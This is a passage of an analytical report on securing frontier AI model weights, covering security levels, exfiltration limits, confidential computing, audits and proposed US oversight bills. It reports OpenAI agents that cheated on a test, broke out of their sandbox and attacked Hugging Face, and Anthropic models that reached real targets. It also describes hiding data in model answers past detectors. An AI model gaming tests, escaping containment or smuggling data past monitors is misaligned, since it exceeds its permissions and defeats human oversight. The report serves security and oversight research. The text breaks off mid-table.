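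The incident does not show that a spy could have taken those weights by the same route. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not looking for models, and they started inside OpenAI's research environment with tools the company had given them. An outside hacker would first have to get in. One private file the agents downloaded from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes. A leading model's weights are thousands of times larger, so limits on outgoing traffic would be a much bigger obstacle to stealing them. OpenAI has also not explained how many further barriers stood between the cluster and the weights.

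The incident is still troubling for weight security because the agents got through by finding and combining zero-days, a method that Anthropic does not claim to stop when a state uses it. OpenAI expects other groups to use models this way deliberately. If they do, people whom the labs assume they can keep out may be able to carry out attacks that once required an expert team.

Anthropic's cases reveal less about how it protects weights, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no connection to its sensitive internal systems, and Claude did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. The cases are better evidence of how Anthropic supervised a supplier and how long it went without checking its records.

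### What the independent investigators could see

Two outside organisations examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In some ways this is better evidence than the Cyber Safety Review Board had for its Microsoft report, which relied heavily on what the company said in meetings.

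METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved. That lower figure may confuse agents with models, since OpenAI had named two models and Hugging Face had described a "swarm" from the start.

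But OpenAI decided what the researchers would investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure were outside the scope. The researchers were also not asked to examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. Someone worried about weights would most want an independent account of these subjects, but the only account is OpenAI's. The company had help from the security firm CrowdStrike, which it retained to assist its outside lawyers.

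OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the review, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

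METR's researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this had influenced "judgment calls" in drafting and redacting the report, although they stood by their conclusions. A review board without subpoena power has the same problem. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which would go further than the one it was able to do.

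Anthropic has since agreed to a METR investigation with broader access, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents (Anthropic). This should make METR less likely to miss earlier warnings that fall outside the dates the company chose.

### Missing comparisons between labs

The Cyber Safety Review Board questioned Microsoft's competitors when it investigated the Microsoft case, but nobody has questioned the labs' competitors about these incidents. Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI in July. It said that its own models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had broken out, and that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. These points were accurate, but Anthropic chose them itself, and it warned that three cases were too few for firm conclusions about its models.

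Journalists have provided part of the missing comparison between labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* linked Anthropic's cases to the outlet's earlier reporting on breaches at three labs that involved the same vendor, and argued that the problem lay in the supply of tests. If so, several labs may have relied on the same weak protection without knowing about each other's problems. A review board could ask all the labs and their suppliers for records.

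As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major developers that had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. By late September, Johnson could also include Meta. The other labs' silence is hard to interpret because they may have had better containment, run fewer such tests or never searched their records.

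### Correcting the first version

Both companies revised their accounts fairly quickly. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model. A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The first post also did not mention the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI disclosed five weeks later. Early press coverage said OpenAI had taken a week or more to understand what was happening, but according to the company's own chronology it took more than two months.

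The independent review also changed the explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI originally wrote that they did it to get test solutions. METR found that they did it mainly to learn how the test would be scored, because they already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's August summary gives much the same explanation as METR.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis too. On 30 July it thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By 31 August it also blamed faults in the models, which explained away evidence that their targets were real and would do harm to complete a narrow task. A larger search later raised the number of cases with Irregular from three to four.

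These corrections came faster than Microsoft's correction about the stolen key. But the companies decided which questions to reopen, and no outside body pressed them as the board had pressed Microsoft.

### What the companies disclosed voluntarily

No law required OpenAI to tell the public about the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*), but not to the public.

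In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. A subpoena could uncover information that OpenAI left out of its reports, such as why staff let the test continue in June. But attorneys general investigate possible violations of the law, so a company's lawyers have a reason to disclose as little as they can.

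The companies deserve credit for what they published voluntarily. OpenAI reported its own missed warnings in detail. It also paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at considerable cost. Anthropic's disclosure in July is even better evidence of candour, because the victims it had reached knew nothing and no journalist had the story. OpenAI's connection to the Hugging Face intrusion might have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and called in law enforcement. OpenAI stayed silent about the German wiki, where no victim was publishing evidence, until Reuters reported the story.

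## Which of the boards' lessons apply to model weights

Most of the failings that recur in the inquiries, and most of the remedies, have counterparts at a lab that holds model weights. But weights differ in three ways from the signing key that hackers stole from Microsoft. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy, so prevention matters more. The file is enormous, which helps the defender. The lab also has to run the model on many chips at once, so the weights are much harder to lock away than a key.

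### From causes to controls

The table pairs each cause with the control it suggests, and shows where that control appears in RAND's security levels.

| Cause in the inquiries | Control for weights | Place in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown assets | A list of every copy | SL2, stricter at SL3 |
| Excessive access | Few people and programs with standing access | SL1, much stricter at SL3 |
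| Missing logs | Records of access that an intruder cannot alter | SL1 and SL2, with hardware protection at SL4 |
| Weak acquired firms and suppliers | Security checks on partners | SL2, and as strict as the lab's own security at SL3 |
| Output put before security | Leaders who will delay a product | A general "security mindset" at SL2, firm priority at SL4 |

Labs make many copies of a model's weights as they save snapshots during training, run experiments and serve the public from many servers. RAND warned that one poorly protected copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. At SL2, a lab has to block untracked copies or search for them regularly. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with labs on defences against the most capable states, told a conference that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2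 rules out (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Copies should be easier to find than Log4j was, because terabyte-sized files are hard to overlook unless someone has split or compressed them.

**Access.** The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought so low a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The number matters less if researchers work through an interface that lets them run experiments on the weights without reading the whole file. The programs behind that interface need the same scrutiny as the people, since a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code, and wants tools to audit and rewrite it. A quicker remedy is to give very little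 of that code access to the weights.

**Logs.** Neither Microsoft nor the CIA had the logs to determine what thieves had taken. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for recording every sensitive interaction in a log that can be added to but not edited. To protect weights, someone also has to read the log in time to interrupt the copying. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert. A lab should therefore decide in advance who may cut off outgoing traffic without asking a manager.

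**Partners.** The compromised laptop from Affirmed Networks gave hackers a way into Microsoft. A lab that buys a company should search that company's computers for intruders before connecting them to its own. A lab's cloud providers are a bigger concern, because they run the buildings and machines that hold its weights, and their staff may be able to get physical access to the hardware. RAND pointed to one or possibly two earlier leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, which nobody could undo. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so no hacker had to break into their networks.

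**Leaders.** After a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys, in effect putting availability ahead of security. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security first. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. SL4 already requires leaders to put preventing leaks ahead of other goals and to let the security team refuse to compromise.

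A conscientious leader may still find this hard to sustain. Nevo argues that a lab bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that a lab that spends heavily on security alone falls behind its competitors. The Cyber Safety Review Board could reasonably ask Microsoft to delay new features, because its rivals had already invested in better login systems. No frontier lab is known to have invested comparably in stopping state hackers, so the same request would put a single lab at a greater disadvantage.

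Apart from the demands on leaders, these controls fall mostly within RAND's security levels SL1 to SL3. The inquiries largely uncovered basic failures, so a lab that applied every lesson would be well prepared for criminals and insiders. It would still have little guidance on the measures that RAND recommends only for defending against states.

### Revoking a key and losing a model

Microsoft could not recover the emails that Storm-0558 had taken, but invalidating the stolen key stopped the hackers from using it to read more.

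A lab cannot disable stolen weights. It can fix the flaw that let the thief in, but that protects only the next model. The stolen copy will lose commercial value as better models appear, though it may remain useful for surveillance or for attacks on poorly defended targets.

Several of the Cyber Safety Review Board's technical recommendations limit what a thief can do with a stolen key: monthly rotation, separate keys for each customer and records of issued tokens. These have no real equivalent for model weights. The board's recommendation of isolated storage still applies, because it is meant to prevent the theft itself.

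### How long the weights take to leave

The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Dividing that size by the speed of the connection gives the minimum time a thief would need to send the weights out. The table compares the weights with a 2,048-bit signing key.

| | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
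|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Key, 2,048 bits | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.002 milliseconds |

The weights are about four billion times larger than the key. A key fits into one short message, so no practical limit on traffic will stop it from being stolen. A limit can delay the theft of weights, but the delay only helps if the lab notices in time. OpenAI took about nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is almost as long as the slower transfer. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network for about four months in 2021, long enough to copy this model a dozen times at 10 megabits a second.

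To make the transfer last a year, the lab would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 250 kilobits a second. That is roughly 8,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for 100 simultaneous answers at 80 tokens a second each. This might be enough for a research team, but not for a public service with millions of users. RAND recorded a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

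*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), uses a physical limit as the last line of defence. The lab would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connections. Hardware would cap the traffic leaving each enclave, so the cap would hold even if every other protection failed and nobody noticed. To stay under the cap, the lab could process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. According to the draft, this works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output.

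An attacker can weaken such a limit in several ways. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter halves the time, usually with some loss of quality. A thief who finds ten routes, each carrying 10 megabits a second, needs less than a day. Someone with access to the building can bypass the network by copying the weights to a drive, since a terabyte fits on one the size of a thumb. The draft standard creates some of this risk because labs would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives and protect them in transit.

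An intruder could also hide data in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether answers are what the model should have produced, and letting a server send messages only in reply to requests. These checks reduce how much data can leak but don't stop it entirely. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a detector on four models and found that some hidden signals carrying only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the hypothetical model would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking the key would take about 70,000. Such checks could therefore make stealing weights impractically slow but still leave passwords, keys and short descriptions of training methods exposed.

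### Why a lab cannot put its weights in a key vault

Microsoft now keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, which produce signatures without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the surrounding computer can therefore request signatures only until the company shuts them out.

A device that did this for weights would solve much of the problem of revocation. An intruder could question the model during the break-in but would not have a copy of it afterwards. They could still train another model on the answers (distillation). RAND recommended developing such devices for AI.

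Sealed modules for model weights are much harder to build than modules for signing keys. Signing is a small calculation, and its software rarely needs to change, so one sealed device can do all of it. A large model has to read a big share of its weights for every token it produces, and those weights are spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. Researchers also change the surrounding software all the time.

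Confidential computing is the closest substitute. The processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area, where it decrypts them to do the calculation. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the chip provides cryptographic proof that it is genuine and running approved code. Someone who has taken over the rest of the computer should then see only encrypted data. This would also let a lab rely less on the honesty of its cloud provider's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a sensible next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production use.

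In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found important gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so they could not protect themselves independently. Makers of commercial chips also did not claim that their chips could withstand physical attacks. More subtly, an intruder might combine several individually approved operations in a way that reveals the weights.

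The draft describes two possible remedies for that last problem. One is an experimental design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted system and checks the sequence of tasks. The other is to allow only a limited set of operations that someone has verified to be safe in combination, which avoids waiting for chip makers but makes the lab's own software more complicated. Changes to the chips take years, so labs would have to ask for them long before they need them.

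### What the higher levels would take

SL5 was still out of reach when Nevo wrote his essay, after RAND's study. He wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

The draft standard assumes an attack by roughly 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The lab would keep its computers in buildings designed to requirements based on the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against stray electronic signals. It would run only tested and signed code near the weights, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

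The draft leaves some fundamental questions open, including whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help and whether any encrypted long-distance connection would be safe from these attackers. If no such connection is safe, a lab could not easily train one model across several sites. One speculative alternative is for staff to carry training results between sites on drives every day.

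Estimates of the time needed depend on how much governments and companies are willing to do:

- **RAND (2024):** some of the measures may take years.
- **Nevo:** a national "sprint" of two to three years, led by the White House.
- **SL5 Task Force (2026):** a design ready for use by 2028 or 2029, which a lab could then activate within six months.

The task force is trying to give labs the option of SL5 without forcing them to use it immediately. Labs could defer much of the cost until they needed the protection, but they would have to recognise the need at least six months ahead. That is difficult when models improve quickly. In 2026, Anthropic went from confidence in its defences to an emergency hardening drive in about six weeks.

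The schedule may also be too slow. The draft is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could reach a similar point as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

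Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. A government can raise that much money, but labs may find the effect on research harder to accept. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt collaboration. Thiergart thought that the strict separation of information common in US government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Government security clearances would also be too slow, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens.

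None of these sources gives a reliable estimate of how much isolation would slow research. Anthropic's test environments for isolated work may eventually provide one, at least for that company. The effect of isolation also depends on what the lab sells. A business that serves the public needs fast connections to millions of people. If most of a model's value comes from research inside the lab, as predicted in the draft standard, the lab would lose fewer customers, but isolation might slow the work it most wants to speed up.

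### Is ordinary security enough?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that labs need the more exotic measures, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of well-built basic systems, which let a security team see what is happening and respond. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the industry's version of these basics: minimal access, approval by two or more administrators for critical tasks, encryption, monitoring of staff and regular tests by hired attackers.

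The inquiries support this view to some extent. The shared passwords at the CIA and the unrepaired weaknesses at SingHealth needed ordinary fixes rather than shielded buildings. RAND gives a similar example from the password company LastPass, where a breach began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

Cost matters too. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, but neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. Those six included shared security guidance, specifications for realistic attack tests and plans for responding to incidents. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular,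 which sells such tests. Even so, a lab with limited time would be sensible to finish the more cost-effective work first.

Ordinary defences may not be enough, because a state can outlast them. Criminals usually move on when a target becomes too hard to breach, but an intelligence service may keep trying for years and collect zero-days. RAND cites a 2017 estimate that a typical zero-day stays secret for five years after discovery, though AI models that search for flaws may have shortened this. Several layers of software can stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty. In one attack, hackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company that knows far more about intrusions than most AI labs.

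Isolation also has limits. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's nuclear facilities through suppliers, even though the target was not connected to the internet. This is why RAND requires several independent protections and why SL4 calls for staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that labs have started to recruit such people. Experienced staff can help a lab decide which defences matter, but they cannot add features that its chips lack.

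The published cases also make ordinary security look sufficient when it may not be. State hackers have little reason to use a valuable zero-day when they can guess a password, so inquiries into badly defended organisations will mostly find simple methods. These inquiries reveal little about what the same hackers would try if the simple methods failed.

Good basic security would still make theft much harder. A lab that can force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations will deter many attempts, though perhaps not one on the world's most capable model. RAND advises making each level work properly before investing in the next, but starting early on whatever takes years to build. A lab that expects to need SL5 before the end of the decade would therefore secure its passwords and copies of the weights now, while negotiating with chip makers and planning new buildings.

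## Proposals and trials of outside review for AI labs

Outsiders mostly see what an AI lab chooses to show them, so they would have little way of knowing whether its defences worked even if it were to track every copy of its weights, cap outgoing traffic and hire former intelligence officers. In 2026 members of Congress, researchers and one of the labs, Anthropic, proposed ways to change this. METR, the non-profit that studied OpenAI's escaped agents, has also carried out a few reviews from inside the labs.

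### What credible review needs

The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the disputes over labs' ratings suggest six requirements for a body that judges whether a lab can keep its weights from a state:

1. **A trigger that does not wait for a theft.** The lab may never notice one. A review should also be able to start on a schedule, after a near miss, when a model becomes much more capable, or when an employee raises the alarm.
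2. **Access to systems and staff.** Reviewers need to test controls, read the list of exceptions to them, and talk to engineers in private.
3. **Experts with security clearances.** Much of what is known about state hackers' best methods is classified.
4. **Independence from labs and politicians.** A reviewer who depends on the lab for the next invitation, or on a minister for the job, has a reason to be gentle.
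5. **Publication.** Customers, legislators and other labs need to know the conclusion and enough of the reasoning to judge it.
6. **Follow-up.** Somebody has to return and check whether the lab fixed what the reviewers found.

Some of these requirements conflict. Most people who know how intelligence services break into networks work or have worked for a government, so a reviewer with the right experience may not be independent. Reviewers who are given more access can also safely publish less of what they see. A review can be useful without meeting all six requirements, but reviewers without access can only comment on documents. Anthropic made this complaint about its December rating.

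### Two bills for a new investigation board

Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a board with strong formal independence. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party, as Johnson reported. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability, and would work separately from regulators' enforcement cases. The old board did not assign fault either, but it had no such powers or safeguards.

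Markey's board might still be unable to investigate a theft of weights. Its reviews would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, but human hackers working for a foreign government could copy a private lab's weights without using an AI agent. Even a theft by an agent might not qualify. US law usually treats infrastructure as critical if its destruction or incapacity would badly damage the country, and a lab can keep running its model after its weights are copied.

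The bill's provision for "near misses" has a similar limit. It covers only narrowly averted unauthorised hacks by agents, so poorly guarded weights that nobody has attacked would not count. The board could also investigate systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight, which is probably its best way to examine weak defences before an incident. But a lab that did not want to be examined could dispute that this power covers its defences. Congress could settle this by naming both the theft of weights and inadequate protection of them in the bill.

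Two months later, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, the bill that DiMolfetta described as creating a cyber and AI review board. According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), the bill's official title describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA that would "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents". Theft of weights is a cyber incident in the ordinary sense, so it fits this description better than it fits Markey's. Weak defences that haven't led to an incident don't fit, because there would be no root cause to find.

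Robert Silvers, who chaired the old board, supports the ROOT CAUSE Act because it would require reviews by law. But putting the new board inside CISA would repeat a weakness of the old board, since CISA itself might be at fault. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had already asked the department to examine the old board's structure before reviving it. Hanson reported that Garbarino said the board had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

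Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. The next Congress may be more willing to act. House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new security rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing the laws it already has (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). There is some support in both parties. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

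### Bills for testing, audits and reports

Other bills would start a review before anything has gone wrong. A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing of frontier models before their public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). A review timed to release would come too late to protect weights, because a spy can steal a model as soon as the lab has trained it, and labs may use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Release is still a sensible time to test what a model can do for its users.

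The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations. These auditors would check twice a year whether a developer was complying with the bill and whether its safety framework was adequate, ArcaMax reported. They would send the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. A developer that broke the audit rules or misled the auditors could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive" audit requirements.

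The draft would also give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An agency that receives detailed audits needs staff who can judge their quality.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also displace parts of California, New York and Illinois laws that deal with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warned that the displacement of state rules did not depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties,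 the state rules would stay displaced and developers might have no duty at all.

Some groups want Congress to go further. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They also wanted the government, not the labs, to set the safety standards. This matters for security because an auditor who only checks a lab against its own framework may approve a lab that promised very little.

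### What labs have to report now

California's frontier AI law, SB-53, requires labs to report the theft of model weights within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury. The rule would therefore not require a lab to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and quietly studied it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and probably narrowed the duty to report such thefts.

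The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by their harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice specifically covers exfiltrated weights, with a first report due within five days.

California and the EU treat weak defences differently. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but sets no minimum standard. The EU AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a lab with weak defences could break the law even if nothing is stolen. The Act does not specify which attackers "adequate" protection has to stop.

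In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a stricter reporting rule than California's. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if no one had been harmed. The deadline would run from when the developer had facts that would support a reasonable belief that a theft had occurred, so it could not wait for proof.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would try to make such reports more candid. Certain developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill would bar anyone from using material against a developer in civil, criminal or administrative cases if it was created only for a report. Labs that failed to report would still face risk, because the Secretary could issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2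 million for each violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

A duty to report can help only after a lab notices something. The CIA would have had nothing to report for most of the year after its hacking tools disappeared.

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private audits. Its 48 authors come from universities, think tanks and testing organisations. It defines an audit as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. It includes model theft among the risks auditors should cover.

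They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public evidence, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
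| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions on trust across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously and rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL describes how certain auditors can be of their findings, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) describe the attackers a lab can withstand. An AAL-1 audit might credit a lab with SL4 defences while relying heavily on the lab's own account. A more thorough audit might establish with little doubt that the lab had reached only SL2.

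Audits at AAL-1 or AAL-2 cannot rule out determined deception, but they could still catch many problems, including ones the lab may not know about, such as a forgotten copy of its weights or a firewall exception that somebody added for a weekend.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors technical evidence, governance records and interviews with staff. Some auditors could study the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use AI to summarise records that are too secret to share. The company could correct factual errors but not choose the conclusions. Its board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

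Under this plan, an audit's findings would lapse once the conditions they were based on changed. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. This approach is especially valuable for protecting weights. Anthropic lost confidence in its own defences within about six weeks in 2026, so an annual certificate could have been out of date for most of the year.

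One weakness of the plan is that an auditor paid by the lab may fear losing the contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, limits on moving between jobs at labs and jobs at auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't invalidate the plan, but governments should not let auditors set their own rules.

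### What seven compliance regimes suggest

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in seven US regimes that impose security standards on older industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

Researchers found that security regimes need a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and a means of enforcing it. When any of these is weak, fewer organisations comply and security gaps are more common. The old cyber review board could investigate and make recommendations but could not check compliance or enforce anything, so by this standard it was never a substitute for a regulator.

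The researchers then compared four options for AI developers. Their ratings are below, with the last column's scale reversed so that "high" means a heavy burden.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects all high-risk developers and tests their defences | High | High | High |
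| Approval for federal use | Developers meet security standards in order to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government helps with standards, intelligence, attack tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues thought only the first option had a good chance of enforcing defences against states. It would include in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and government-run penetration tests. The institute could order repairs, impose rising penalties and suspend a developer's operations.

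The ratings are informed judgements about regimes that do not exist, so their steady progression from high to low deserves some caution. A regime can also approve a badly protected system. The CIA had accredited the network that held its hacking tools, even though users shared administrator passwords and nobody monitored what they did. Penetration tests are the best safeguard against this, because they check whether someone can actually break into an approved system.

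### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June framework would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly bring in an outside evaluator. The evaluator could read the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish a review, including its view on whether the company's redactions were justified.

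Outside review would help with a gap in Anthropic's August report, which did not say which six of its ten security controls had undisclosed caveats. An evaluator who saw all six could tell the public whether the caveats were minor without revealing them to attackers.

The framework is less demanding about security itself. The evaluator would assess risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and gather information about safeguards. Anthropic does not say that the evaluator must inspect the network or test whether a spy could steal the weights. Developers would run their own penetration tests, then tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and their progress on repairs. Anthropic supports government-run tests only as trials, "as the field matures".

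Anthropic's proposal would make reviewers more independent than under the usual arrangement, in which a company picks its own. Pooled or public money could fund the evaluators, and the government could assign them to developers at random. The proposal would also bar intentionally false statements about compliance and let agencies seek fines. Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to comply, so it has an interest in rules it finds acceptable. But some of these terms would give outsiders more freedom to embarrass it.

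### What METR's reviews have shown

METR's two best-known reviews inside AI labs in 2026 examined what AI models had done or could do, not whether a lab could protect its weights. They are still the best recent evidence of how a lab behaves when it gives outsiders access.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's study of its agents. AI companies generally control the scope, terms and timing of such work, as Johnson reported. Even honest and capable researchers can therefore answer their assigned question well while the agreement excludes a more damaging one.

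METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outside reviewer with access to internal data was able to contradict a lab publicly.

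But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its conclusion, but readers had to trust its judgement about much of the evidence. Under Anthropic's own June framework, readers of a company's risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar overall conclusion. The November review fell short of that standard, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions.

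The same difficulty would be worse in a review of weight security, which could not be published in full because the most informative evidence might be a working route to the weights. A second reviewer with the same access could check the first one's conclusion in private, but neither of METR's reviews had one.

### The designs compared

The table compares the main designs with the six requirements. A dash means the proposal's public outline does not settle the point. The public outline of the ROOT CAUSE Act consists mainly of its official title.

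| Design | Trigger | Access | Cleared experts | Independence | Publication | Follow-up |
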